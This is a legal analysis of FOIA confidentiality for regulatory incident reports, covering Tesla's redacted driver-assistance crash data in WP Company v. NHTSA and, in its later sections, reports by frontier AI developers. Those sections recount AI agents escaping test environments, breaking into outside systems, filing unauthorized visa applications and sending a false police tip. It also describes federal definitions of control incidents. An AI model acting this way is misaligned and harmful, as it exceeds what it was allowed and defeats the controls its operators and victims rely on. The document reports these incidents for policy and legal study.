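Suppose a journalist requests the manufacturer's full reply. Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987 to make agencies' notice procedures more uniform, directs agencies to set up procedures for notifying companies when someone requests their confidential commercial information (White House, 1987). The Justice Department describes the principle behind the order as a right to notice and an opportunity to object before the agency decides whether to disclose.

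FOIA does not require this notice, and Congress did not add such a requirement when it amended the law in 2016, as Castellano notes in *FOIA Exemption 4 After Argus Leader And The FOIA Improvement Act*, a 2022 guide for companies that deal with the government. Many agencies have put the requirement in their own regulations.

Typically, the agency sends the company a form letter, a copy of the request and the documents it plans to release. The company then has a short time to identify what it wants withheld and explain why. Castellano recommends returning one copy with the sensitive passages highlighted and another with them blacked out, which the official can forward to the requester. He also warns companies to read the agency's letter critically, because many agencies had not updated their form letters to reflect the recent changes in the law.

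At most agencies, this may be the first time a company has to justify its claim in detail, but NHTSA will already have the manufacturer's reasons on file. Either way, the official hears from a company that knows exactly what the paragraph says. Part 512 does not give the journalist a chance to answer the company's reasons before the decision.

If the agency withholds the paragraph, the journalist can sue to get it. If the agency decides to release it, the manufacturer can bring a reverse-FOIA suit to stop the release.

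| | Requester's suit | Reverse-FOIA suit |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the agency release the information | Stop the agency from releasing it |
| Who has the burden of proof | The agency | The submitter |
| How the judge reviews the decision | From scratch | With deference to the agency |

### The submitter's lawsuit

The basic rules for reverse-FOIA suits come from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1979 decision in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown*. Chrysler had submitted information about its employment practices because it was a government contractor. It sued to stop the government from releasing the information, arguing that both FOIA and the Trade Secrets Act prohibited disclosure.

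The Court held that Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but does not require it to, so a company cannot use FOIA to block a release. Chrysler could not sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act either, because it is a criminal law that gives companies no right to sue. However, Chrysler could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agency decisions. A judge can overturn a decision under that law if it is "not in accordance with law", which includes a disclosure that violates the Trade Secrets Act. When the case returned to the appeals court, the judges confirmed in *Chrysler Corporation v. Schlesinger* that courts should base this review on the record the agency had when it decided.

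A federal employee who breaks the Trade Secrets Act by disclosing business information without legal authorization faces a fine, up to a year in prison, and dismissal. FOIA authorizes disclosure when no exemption applies. If Exemption 4 applies, an official who wants to release the information may need authority from another law. For example, Congress has allowed NHTSA to disclose even information covered by the Trade Secrets Act when necessary to carry out the auto safety law.

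For an individual official, releasing the paragraph looks riskier than withholding it. An official who misjudges Exemption 4 and releases too much may have committed a crime, and nobody can make the information secret again. NHTSA's 2016 proposal treated the Trade Secrets Act as covering everything in Exemption 4, so its staff had reason to see this danger in every claim. Withholding too much usually just causes a delay. If the journalist sues and wins, the agency releases the paragraph and may have to pay the journalist's legal fees. FOIA allows a disciplinary inquiry into arbitrary withholding only after a court has ordered release, awarded fees and formally questioned the employee's conduct.

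An official who follows the procedure and writes down a reasonable explanation probably faces little risk of prosecution. The rules for lawsuits also help an agency that wants to disclose, because the manufacturer in a reverse-FOIA suit has to show that the decision was arbitrary, lacked sufficient evidence or was otherwise unlawful. Castellano therefore advises companies to concentrate on persuading the agency to withhold the information, and then to support the agency in court if the requester sues.

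### The requester's lawsuit

A journalist whose request is denied can appeal within the agency and then sue. In court, the agency has the burden of proof, which it usually tries to meet with sworn declarations from officials or company employees and a Vaughn index. The index, named after a 1973 case, lists the withheld material and the reason for withholding each item. The judge can also inspect the documents privately but does not have to.

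The burden of proof formally favors the requester, but the journalist has to argue about a paragraph without reading it. If an employee swears that the test method would save a competitor months of work, the journalist can reply that the explanation is vague or that similar methods are already public, but would struggle to say more without knowing what the test was.

The submitter can often join the case on the agency's side. In *Center for Auto Safety v. U.S. Department of Treasury* (2015), a consumer group sought records of the 2009 bankruptcies of Chrysler and General Motors. The Treasury released more than 65,000 pages but, at GM's request, withheld about 452 documents in full and 90 in part. GM joined the lawsuit to defend that decision. The case began in 2011, and the U.S. District Court was still considering these documents in 2015. Tesla also joined the *Washington Post*'s lawsuit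 against NHTSA over crash data and won in part, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

A lawyer for a government watchdog group told Salon (2019) that the government wins FOIA cases much more often than it loses. But NHTSA had a poor record. It had lost to a researcher who wanted the data behind a claim about Tesla's Autopilot.

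### What happens when the agency is late?

Requesters may wait years before an agency has to prove anything. Aaron Greenspan sued NHTSA and its parent department over FOIA requests in February 2022. In messages attached to his complaint, the FOIA office at NHTSA (2022) wrote that complex requests could take over a year.

That August, in *Greenspan v. U.S. Department of Transportation et al* (2022), Judge Dabney Friedrich of the federal trial court in Washington declined to make NHTSA process the records faster. She also declined to make it prove that the redacted material was confidential while it was still producing documents, to avoid "piecemeal litigation" over the exemptions. She gave the same answer in February 2024 and was still asking for progress reports four months later.

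Greenspan also argued that NHTSA's confidentiality determinations were overdue, but this did not win him the records when the court ruled in September 2025. Part 512 offers little support for the argument. It sets deadlines but does not say that a company loses its claim when the agency misses one, and it keeps properly claimed information secret until the Chief Counsel decides. Canceling a claim because the agency missed its deadline would also punish the company for the agency's delay. FOIA's main remedy for delay is to let the requester sue before the agency finishes. Even so, an agency can keep information from the public for years by not deciding.

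### The cost of claiming too much

Part 512 sets no fine for an excessive claim. If a manufacturer marks all of page 12 when only one paragraph is sensitive, the Chief Counsel can reject the claim for the rest of the page. The manufacturer then loses only protection it should not have had, usually after the page has stayed secret for months or longer. Giving a very general explanation for the claim is riskier, because the Chief Counsel can deny the whole claim without letting the manufacturer improve it.

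The threat of perjury does little to discourage broad claims. An official who falsely certifies that information has never left the company could be in serious trouble. But the certificate does not require the official to swear that disclosure would cause competitive harm. The company makes that prediction in the supporting letter and can exaggerate it without telling a provable lie.

Claiming too little can do more harm than claiming too much. If a company forgets to mark a sensitive paragraph and NHTSA puts it in a public file, the company may lose the right to claim confidentiality, and competitors can keep their copies either way. A cautious lawyer therefore has good reason to mark the whole page.

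In 2016 NHTSA proposed to decide some claims on its own initiative to catch those that were too broad. It also wanted to remove wording that it feared could "encourage a casual approach" to filing claims. That wording is still in the rules, and even the proposal did not include a fine.

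## What did courts decide about crash reports from automated driving?

In March 2026 a federal court in Washington ruled on which parts of Tesla's crash reports NHTSA may keep from the public. The case, *WP Company v. NHTSA*, is probably the closest courts have come to testing a trade secret claim over AI incident reports. The reports cover crashes in which software was controlling the car at the time or shortly before. Tesla had to submit them to the government, and it claimed that their most informative parts were confidential. The court let NHTSA withhold Tesla's descriptions of the crashes and its hardware and software versions. But NHTSA did not convince the court that Tesla would be harmed if the public learned whether each car had been driving in conditions that Tesla designed its system for.

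### Which crashes companies have to report

NHTSA has required companies to submit these reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers two kinds of technology. Driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), can steer a car and control its speed, but a human driver has to supervise them. Automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, do all the driving themselves.

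A company has to report a crash only if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. This window includes crashes in which the driver took over or the system shut off at the last moment, so a report does not by itself show that the software caused the crash. For driver assistance, the crash must also be serious, for example because someone died or went to the hospital. The threshold for automated driving systems is much lower.

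Companies fill in a form with separate fields for facts such as the vehicle, the road, the speed and the injuries. They can mark three of the fields as confidential business information:

- the version of the driving system
- whether the car was within the system's "operational design domain", meaning the roads and conditions that the company designed it for
- the crash narrative, which describes in free text what happened

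NHTSA publishes the reports in large spreadsheets, with a notice of redaction in place of anything it treats as confidential.

The agency loosened the order on April 24, 2025. According to Mondaq's *Driving into 2026*, the change was part of Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's framework for automated vehicles, which was meant partly to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers." Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one. They no longer have to report a driver assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing, and they can leave out some minor crashes of automated driving systems that cause less than $1,000 of damage. Tesla was still redacting the same three fields in 2026, even after the amendment.

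NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had found numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crash. Tesla reported a fatal crash of November 28, 2023 on June 27, 2024, according to NHTSA's file on a later investigation (NHTSA, 2026). A long gap is not necessarily a violation, because the deadline runs from the day the company learns of the crash. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla when it had first received notice of each crash.

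### What the *Washington Post* and Tesla argued

The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA in May 2024, according to Law360. It wanted records about the safety of vehicles with driver assistance, including the hidden fields in the crash data and the exact crash locations. CBT News' *Tesla tries to bury the truth about Autopilot crashes* reports the newspaper's complaint that the public data left out the software version, the state of the road and whether the driver was paying attention.

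Tesla joined the case on NHTSA's side and asked the judge in June 2025 to rule against the newspaper. In its motion, Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software (Hurd, 2025, *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries 'Competitive Harm' Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*). As in its letters to NHTSA, it added that this would spare them the cost of learning these things themselves.

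Tesla also warned of "disparagement harm." It said competitors might draw "speculative conclusions" about a certain version or feature and promote their own technology at Tesla's expense. Tesla added that these conclusions could well be wrong, because a crash report may reflect only a preliminary investigation.

Tesla's two arguments somewhat undercut each other, because if the reports are too preliminary to support sound conclusions, a rival's engineers will not learn much from them. The disparagement argument also resembles the insurer CNA's complaint about bad publicity, which the D.C. Circuit rejected in 1987, but Tesla described competitors using the data in their marketing, whereas CNA mostly feared the public's reaction.

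The newspaper replied that Tesla's drivers can already see some of this information. A driver can look up the software version on the car's touch screen or in a phone app, and Tesla does not require its customers to keep it secret.

### How the court ruled on each field

The court ruled on March 25, 2026. The results below come from Mealey's and FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a running digest of FOIA decisions.

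| Information | Result |
|---|---|
| Tesla's hardware and software versions | NHTSA may withhold them |
| Tesla's crash narratives | NHTSA may withhold them |
| Whether Tesla's cars were within the operational design domain | NHTSA has not shown that release would cause harm |
| Information from other manufacturers | NHTSA has not justified withholding it |
| Exact crash locations | Undecided, because the court needs to know more about the privacy interests |

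NHTSA first had to show that the information was confidential. It pointed out that manufacturers had requested confidential treatment and that it had granted their requests. The court said this might indicate how companies treat the information but was not enough to prove it. The test is how "the particular party" customarily treats its information, not what is normal in the industry. Tesla had submitted its own evidence, which filled the gaps in NHTSA's declaration for at least some fields, but NHTSA's redactions of other manufacturers' information failed.

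This part of the ruling makes it harder for an agency to defend secrecy for companies that do not defend it themselves. A letter requesting confidential treatment, like those Tesla regularly sends, may be enough to persuade NHTSA's Chief Counsel, but in court somebody has to explain under oath what the company does to keep the information private.

The court then rejected the newspaper's argument that the data was not confidential because drivers could see it on touch screens and phone apps. A driver can see individual data points from one car, but NHTSA holds the same kind of data for all the reported crashes. The court did not think that drivers' access to their own cars' data ended the confidentiality of the full set.

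This reasoning makes sense for a spreadsheet with thousands of rows. A rival with every version number could count the crashes that followed each software update, which no single driver could do. To calculate a crash rate, it would also need to know how many miles cars had driven on each version. The reasoning is less convincing for a single fatal crash, because a rival would learn almost nothing about Tesla's fleet from one version number. NHTSA could reply that if it released the number for one crash, it would soon have to release the numbers for all of them.

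The court also considered whether the government had promised to keep the information private. In *Argus Leader*, the Supreme Court left partly open whether such a promise matters, but this court, like other judges in Washington, treated it as relevant. NHTSA had "routinely" granted Tesla's confidentiality requests, with few exceptions, and the court found that Tesla had reasonably come to rely on this.

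This finding is somewhat circular, because NHTSA's past generosity toward Tesla became a reason it could keep withholding the information. Justice Breyer had warned about a similar arrangement. NHTSA could probably avoid this problem for future reports by announcing that it will publish narratives, since companies would then have no promise of confidentiality to rely on.

### Why did one field fare differently?

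To withhold even confidential information, an agency usually has to show that releasing it would cause foreseeable harm. The court required "genuine harm" to the submitter's economic or business interests that would discourage others from giving the government similar information. According to Mealey's, the versions and narratives met this standard because their release would cause competitive harm.

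The court did not approve withholding the operational design domain field, because the parties still had a genuine dispute about whether releasing it would do foreseeable harm. The court did not order NHTSA to publish the field, and the agency can try again with better evidence, but the ruling shows that the harm requirement has some force. The result probably differed because the field only records whether the car was somewhere its system was meant to work, and a competitor can't copy much from a yes or a no.

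The second half of the harm test fits crash reports poorly. Companies have to file them whatever NHTSA does with them, so publication could hardly stop them from submitting. But it could make them write shorter and vaguer narratives, which a regulator may reasonably worry about.

The court also accepted that NHTSA had released everything it could reasonably separate from the exempt material. This may be the most important part of the decision for the narratives, which typically mix technical information with facts that witnesses and police officers already know, such as which car hit which. In principle an agency should black out only the technical information, but NHTSA has been replacing whole narratives with a notice of redaction.

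The locations raised a question of personal privacy, which FOIA's Exemption 6 protects, rather than business secrecy. The court thought the privacy interests were "at most, barely greater than de minimis", since coordinates and addresses in a spreadsheet do not identify anyone by themselves. It wanted more information before weighing those interests against the public's interest.

The decision comes from a trial court, so other judges do not have to follow it. It is still a better guide to incident reports than the case Aaron Greenspan brought against NHTSA in 2022, because the court in the newspaper's case considered secrecy field by field, on a form that is the same for every crash. Greenspan had asked for all emails, letters and subpoenas to or from Tesla about self-driving vehicles since June 2019, which can contain almost any kind of business information.

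### What the redactions hide

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025. In the first, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the center lane of a Florida freeway at about 9:25 p.m. A truck knocked it into a second truck, and the 43-year-old driver died. Three and a half weeks later, just after 3 a.m., another 2020 Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. A pickup truck hit it from behind, and its driver also died.

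Tesla reported both crashes to NHTSA. The public versions of the reports show that a driver assistance system was verified as engaged and that the car was traveling at zero miles per hour. Tesla had the other three fields redacted.

Readers therefore cannot tell why either car stopped. The software might have braked for an obstacle that was not there, or stopped on purpose because the driver was no longer responding. These explanations call for very different remedies. The version field would show whether the two cars were running the same software. The operational design domain field would show whether Tesla meant the system to work on those roads. A narrative might briefly explain why the cars stopped, if Tesla knew when it wrote the report.

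Without those fields, outsiders have to work out which crash a report describes. Journalists at the news site Electrek do this by hand. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), the public reports still give the city, state, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time of day. The journalists convert the time to the local time zone and compare these details with police statements and local news stories. Most of those accounts had described an ordinary accident.

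Several fatal crashes have been identified from redacted reports. Tesla reported 236 driver assistance crashes for July 2026, a monthly record, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). Four were fatal, and none of those had been publicly connected with Autopilot or FSD. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) linked another redacted report to a New Jersey crash in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and a school board member from the Philadelphia suburbs died.

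The July record does not show that the systems are becoming more dangerous. Electrek points out that Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance than any other company's, so more crashes should be expected. Tesla executives told regulators that the reporting requirement is unfair because it makes the company's safety record look worse than it is, according to NPR (2025). Redacting the crash narratives makes this complaint harder to check. Publishing them would help Tesla if most described other drivers running into properly driven Teslas.

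### Other manufacturers and Tesla's own robotaxis

Most large carmakers do not seem to share Tesla's view of what is secret. Lambert found that GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of their narratives, while Tesla redacts 99.9% of its own. Because Tesla files about 85% of all driver assistance reports, nearly 4,000 so far, the public cannot read most of the narratives that NHTSA has collected.

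The court looked only at how Tesla treats its own information, so the fact that several competitors publish their crash narratives did not defeat Tesla's claim. Their choice to publish does count against the idea that a crash narrative necessarily gives away valuable technology, since they evidently find the consequences acceptable. They may also risk less than Tesla, because a few dozen crashes reveal less of a pattern than thousands.

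Tesla's treatment of its robotaxis is a bigger problem for its argument. These cars use an automated driving system, and by the summer of 2026 the public could read details of their crashes. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four reports that Tesla had added by July, including one about a "remote operator collision." The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces the narrative of a report from Dallas in September. The car was going straight near a work zone when it drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour. One of the two riders later said they had sought medical care.

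A competitor could probably do little with that narrative, because it omits how the software detects potholes and why it missed this one. If Tesla's narratives about driver assistance are similar, the case for competitive harm is weak.

A future requester could also use the robotaxi reports to challenge Tesla's claim of confidentiality. Information counts as confidential only if the company customarily and actually keeps it private, and Tesla now lets the public read its robotaxi crash narratives while withholding its driver assistance ones. Tesla could reply that the two sets concern different products and that it has always kept the driver assistance narratives private. A judge might accept this, but Tesla would have to explain why a crash description is a business secret only when a human was supervising the car.

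### Is it enough that the regulator can read everything?

Redactions apply only to the public versions, so NHTSA can act on the complete reports. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told NPR that she "saw crash after crash after crash, predominantly Teslas" when she studied the data. The reports helped NHTSA build the case for the late 2023 recall, in which Tesla agreed to add safeguards to Autopilot. NHTSA has since used a crash report in its investigation of how FSD performs in poor road conditions.

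This is the best argument for letting Tesla keep its narratives secret, but it depends on NHTSA interpreting the data correctly. An earlier dispute shows how the agency can misinterpret data.

After a Florida driver died in 2016 while using Autopilot, NHTSA opened an investigation, which it closed in January 2017. It announced that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had fallen by about 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. The figure compared crash rates per mile before and after installation, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot.

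NHTSA published none of the underlying data. It did not say how many crashes and miles it had counted, as the research company Quality Control Systems complained in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* (2019). Nobody outside the agency could check whether the fall was statistically significant. The company's founder, Randy Whitfield, requested the data under FOIA. NHTSA refused, and he sued successfully (Wolfe, 2019, *Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits*).

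Whitfield found that the result depended on missing mileage data. To compare crash rates before and after cars received Autosteer, NHTSA needed to know each car's mileage when it received the feature, but the data lacked this for more than half of the roughly 44,000 cars. NHTSA left out the miles that could have belonged to either period. This most affected cars with very few recorded miles before Autosteer. Because NHTSA left out miles but not crashes, the crash rate before Autosteer looked higher than it was.

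Whitfield then looked only at the 5,714 cars with complete mileage and found that their crash rate had risen by 59% after Autosteer. This shows that the data could not support the claim NHTSA had made two years earlier. It does not prove that Autosteer caused crashes, because, as Tesla objected, these cars were a small and possibly unusual part of the fleet.

Whitfield needed only mileage and crash counts to find this mistake, not Tesla's source code. A company can plausibly call such information commercial, and a competitor might want it. If a court had applied the rules that followed *Argus Leader*, he might have had a harder time getting the data.

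### Waymo's lawsuit in California

State courts have dealt with similar claims under state public records laws. In January 2022 Waymo sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles over Waymo's application for a permit to run robotaxis. The department had released the application, with Waymo's redactions, to someone who requested it. When the requester objected to the redactions, the department told Waymo it would release the redacted parts unless a court stopped it.

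The hidden passages covered when a human takes over, how Waymo's cars deal with certain driving conditions, and how the company responds to collisions. Waymo argued that these were trade secrets, and that companies would be less open with regulators if the state published them. In February a judge in Sacramento blocked the release.

Waymo's claim over its permit application was stronger than Tesla's claim over its crash narratives. A permit application describes how a company generally runs its cars, including procedures that a rival could adopt, while a crash narrative describes what one car did on one day, usually on a public road. The department also left it to Waymo to defend the redactions, whereas NHTSA defended Tesla's in court. If a regulator takes no position on what is secret, the outcome depends on whether the company or the requester is more willing to pay for a lawyer.

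### What carries over to language models and agents?

A report about an AI agent could include close equivalents of all three disputed fields: the model version, a description of what the agent did, and whether the developer had approved it for the task.

An AI developer could make Tesla's argument about versions, but it would be weaker. Customers usually choose a model by name, and the court's only reason for discounting what Tesla's drivers could see was that NHTSA held so much data in one place. A developer that has reported three incidents has no comparable collection to protect. The argument would be stronger for details that customers never see, such as the version of an internal monitoring tool.

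A narrative about an AI agent can reveal more than a narrative about a car. Tesla can explain why a car hit a pothole by describing only the road and the car's speed. A useful account of why an agent broke into another company's computers may have to describe its instructions, its permissions and the weaknesses of its safeguards. Rivals could copy that information, or attackers could exploit it.

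The question of whether the agent exceeded its limits has a short answer, like the question about the operational design domain. After *WP Company*, an agency would probably struggle to show that disclosing this answer alone could harm a developer's business.

The court counted in Tesla's favor the years in which NHTSA had almost always granted its confidentiality requests. No agency has such a record with reports about language models, and the first agencies to receive them can still decide how much confidentiality to promise. A developer that publishes detailed accounts of some incidents, as Anthropic did with the visa applications, will also find it harder to argue that it customarily keeps such accounts private.

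The design of the reporting form may matter as much as the law. In Tesla's reports, the facts that NHTSA asked for in separate fields mostly remained public, while those that Tesla put in the narrative were withheld. If an agency wants the public to know when an AI agent escaped its limits, whom it affected and whether a safeguard failed, it would do well to ask for each of these separately. If it asks for a single description instead, one technical sentence may be enough to keep the whole description from the public.

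## What protects reports that frontier AI developers make to US federal agencies?

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that one of its AI agents has broken out of its limits. Developers that report anyway can send the same account to several federal bodies. Exemption 4 may protect parts of any copy an agency holds. Other laws can protect some copies far more strongly, depending on who receives them and which law the developer sends them under.

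### Where developers send their reports

After Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its model had filed visa applications on a live government website, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must disclose such incidents immediately. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) A few days later, Hoefer writes, the task force asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Despite the task force's demand, Fischer and Presta write that developers were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report at the end of November.

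On October 16, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices. Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had said that their models escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at these companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred.

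The practices define an "SI control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. This applies even if nobody outside the company is affected. If an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, its actions count as "instructed" and cannot be the primary cause of a control incident. The practices also cover near-misses, which are events that create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

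The practices that the NSA (2026) announced in a press release include notifying the government (practice 9) and sharing information publicly (practice 10). Neither can exempt a report from FOIA, because only Congress can do that. An agency's promise to keep a report private would still help the developer, since the Supreme Court gave weight to such assurances in *Argus Leader*, but the press release contains no such promise. Practice 10 may weaken a developer's claim, because a company cannot call information confidential after publishing it.

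These arrangements will probably change. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists sharing incident information and dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

### Exemption 4 as the default

If a developer simply emails a report to NIST, usually only Exemption 4 will protect the business information in it, and NIST would have to justify each passage it withholds. Information about incidents during testing is harder to protect because the Ninth Circuit's 2025 definition of "commercial" depends on a connection to buying and selling, and an agent that escapes from a test may not be on sale yet. The developer would reply that it tests models in order to sell them.

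A developer can weaken its claim further by carelessly choosing where to send a report. According to Fischer and Presta, when an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. A US agency that received such an email might not have promised to keep it confidential, and courts disagree about whether information needs that promise to be protected.

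### How Exemption 3 differs

Exemption 3 covers information that another federal statute orders or allows agencies to withhold. The statute must either leave the agency no discretion or set particular criteria for withholding. If Congress passed it after October 28, 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3 specifically.

The agency then has to show only that the statute qualifies and covers the information. It does not have to show foreseeable harm, and whether the information is commercial or useful to a competitor matters only if the statute makes that a requirement. Three statutes on cybersecurity and infrastructure qualify, all of which Congress wrote before AI agents started breaking into computers on their own.

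### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

This law encourages companies to exchange warnings about hacking with each other and the government. It protects two kinds of information. "Cyber threat indicators" describe things like a security flaw, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. "Defensive measures" are techniques for detecting, preventing or reducing a threat. When a company shares either kind with a federal agency under the Act, the agency must withhold it from FOIA requesters.

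The developer has to share the information for a cybersecurity purpose, after removing personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. To get the Act's protection against lawsuits, it generally has to use a system run by CISA, the cyber defense agency. The FOIA protection also covers information it shares with other federal agencies.

A break-in that an AI agent carries out without being told to plausibly fits the Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat, which is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security of a system or its data. The definition does not mention a human attacker or require intent. But the main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone gained access intentionally, which Fischer and Presta see as a reason that companies bear no responsibility for most of these break-ins.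 An agent that tries one exploit after another until it gets in seems to be making an "effort" in the ordinary sense, though a requester could argue that the word implies a person.

The Act protects only the indicators and defensive measures in a report. It would cover the flaw the agent exploited. It might also cover the sampling rate in the earlier example, where a developer checks one in every twenty sessions, if the checks are meant to catch intrusions. It would probably not cover an account of when managers learned of the incident.

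The Act was still in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire that month. Three dozen business groups had asked Congress to renew it for ten years, according to *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026). Congress had let the Act lapse in October 2025 and revived it that November. If it lapses again, information that companies have already shared will stay protected, but new reports will need another source of protection.

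### The cyber incident reporting law of 2022

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, will require companies in critical infrastructure sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Unlike the 2015 law, it exempts the whole report from FOIA. It also bars regulators from basing enforcement actions on information they obtained solely through these reports.

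The duty to report does not begin until CISA's final rule takes effect. In July 2026, CISA was expected to finish the rule by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In November, the rule was still awaiting White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

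Large AI developers could well count as part of the information technology sector, but the duty to report falls on the company that experiences the incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face was the victim. NIST, NSA and CISA draw the same distinction by treating an AI system as the source of a control incident and a computer system or information as the target of a cybersecurity incident. OpenAI would more clearly have a duty to report if its agents had seriously damaged its own network.

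CIRCIA also protects voluntary reports to CISA about other cyber incidents, so a developer could report what its agent did to someone else under this law. An agent's break-in meets the basic definition of a cyber incident, which covers events that jeopardize a system or its information "without lawful authority", whatever the intruder's intentions. But the law excludes events that only threatened to do this, so it does not cover many of the near-misses in the October practices.

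A developer might try to claim this protection now, because the law does not expressly delay it until the rule is final. The developer would be wise to state that it is reporting under CIRCIA. A report on CISA's revised incident form may not qualify, because CISA describes the form as separate from CIRCIA reporting and bases it on other laws.

### The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002

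Congress passed this law after the September 11 attacks to persuade private companies to tell the government about weaknesses in power grids, water systems and similar facilities. It covers information about threats to critical infrastructure, the infrastructure's ability to resist them, and related operational problems, as long as that information is not customarily in the public domain.

The developer must submit the information voluntarily to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, and attach a statement that it expects protection under the Act. It must also certify that the information is not customarily public. CISA then decides whether the information qualifies. If it does, FOIA requesters cannot get it or learn who submitted it, and a federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authorization can go to prison for up to a year.

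This protection covers only voluntary reports, meaning those the agency did not use legal authority to compel. The task force's demand for immediate disclosure would probably not disqualify a report, because no statute clearly backs the demand. A future law that made reporting mandatory could make the reports it required ineligible.

An action that an AI agent takes without instructions can fit the definition. The definition covers computer-based attacks and "similar conduct" that breaks the law, harms interstate commerce or threatens public health or safety, so a developer does not have to show that anyone committed a crime. It is harder to show a connection to critical infrastructure, which means systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on the country. A break-in at a power company would qualify much more easily than one at a platform for sharing AI models.

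### Incidents that involve no hacking

Many control incidents fit none of the three statutes. NIST, NSA and CISA give the examples of agents that contact outsiders or make financial transactions without authorization. Anthropic's model submitted its visa forms through a website that was open to applicants, and another Anthropic model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Reports on these episodes may contain sensitive details about Anthropic's safeguards, but the cyber statutes do little to protect them.

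### Reports to the NSA and the White House

A 1959 law protects almost any information about the NSA's activities, and courts treat it as an Exemption 3 statute. In 2010 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, asked the NSA for its communications with Google about a cyberattack on the company. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any. The D.C. Circuit upheld this answer in 2012, partly because companies might hesitate to contact the NSA if requesters could expose those contacts. The same reasoning could cover a developer's message to the NSA about an escaped agent, even if the message contained no business secrets.

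FOIA may not apply to a report that goes only to the White House task force. Courts have held that the law does not cover the President's immediate staff, or White House units that only advise and assist the President. If the task force has substantial authority of its own, a court might treat it as an agency. The Department of War is an agency, so if Michael's office receives the reports, the public can request them and the Department will have to cite an exemption to withhold them.

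### The same sentence in five places

Suppose an agent escapes from a security test and enters a water utility's control system. The developer reports, "On June 3 our agent logged in to the utility's control system with a password it found online." Nothing in this sentence is a trade secret. The utility knows about the login, and a rival developer could not use the date or the password's origin to build anything. The developer has not announced the incident, and a journalist requests the report.

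| Recipient | Law most likely to apply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, by ordinary email | Exemption 4 | NIST probably has to release most or all of the sentence |
| CISA, as threat information | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | CISA withholds how the agent got in, but may have to release the date |
| CISA, with the required statement | Critical Infrastructure Information Act | CISA withholds the sentence and the developer's name |
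| NSA | The 1959 law on NSA activities | The NSA withholds everything and may not confirm that a report exists |
| White House task force | Possibly no FOIA coverage | The journalist may have no right to request it |

The developer can therefore keep this sentence from the journalist without showing that the sentence has commercial value. If the developer instead sends NIST a description of its monitoring software, the agency may have to defend each redaction, even though the description would be far more useful to a competitor.

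A developer that reports through several channels may lose this advantage. Hoefer notes that the October practices set up channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA. The 2002 law does not protect a copy that another agency received independently, so an experienced requester would ask NIST first. The developer also cannot control the utility's own records, which the journalist can request under state law if a city owns the utility.

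### Secrecy about the testing framework

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

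Exemption 4 would be a weak ground for withholding the framework's own rules, because it does not cover text that officials wrote. Some judges have also declined to apply it to contract terms that an agency and a company negotiated. Exemption 4 could cover test results or technical details that a developer supplied. To withhold the rest, the government would need another exemption, such as the one for classified information or the one for internal deliberations. The deliberations exemption generally protects drafts and advice, and is a poor fit for a policy already in use.

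The terms of the framework could also affect later requests for incident reports. If officials promised developers confidentiality for anything found during testing, a developer whose model escapes from a test could cite that promise under *Argus Leader* to oppose releasing the report. While the terms are secret, a journalist requesting the report cannot tell whether officials made such a promise or which incidents it covers.

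## What do state AI laws and federal bills let developers keep from the public?

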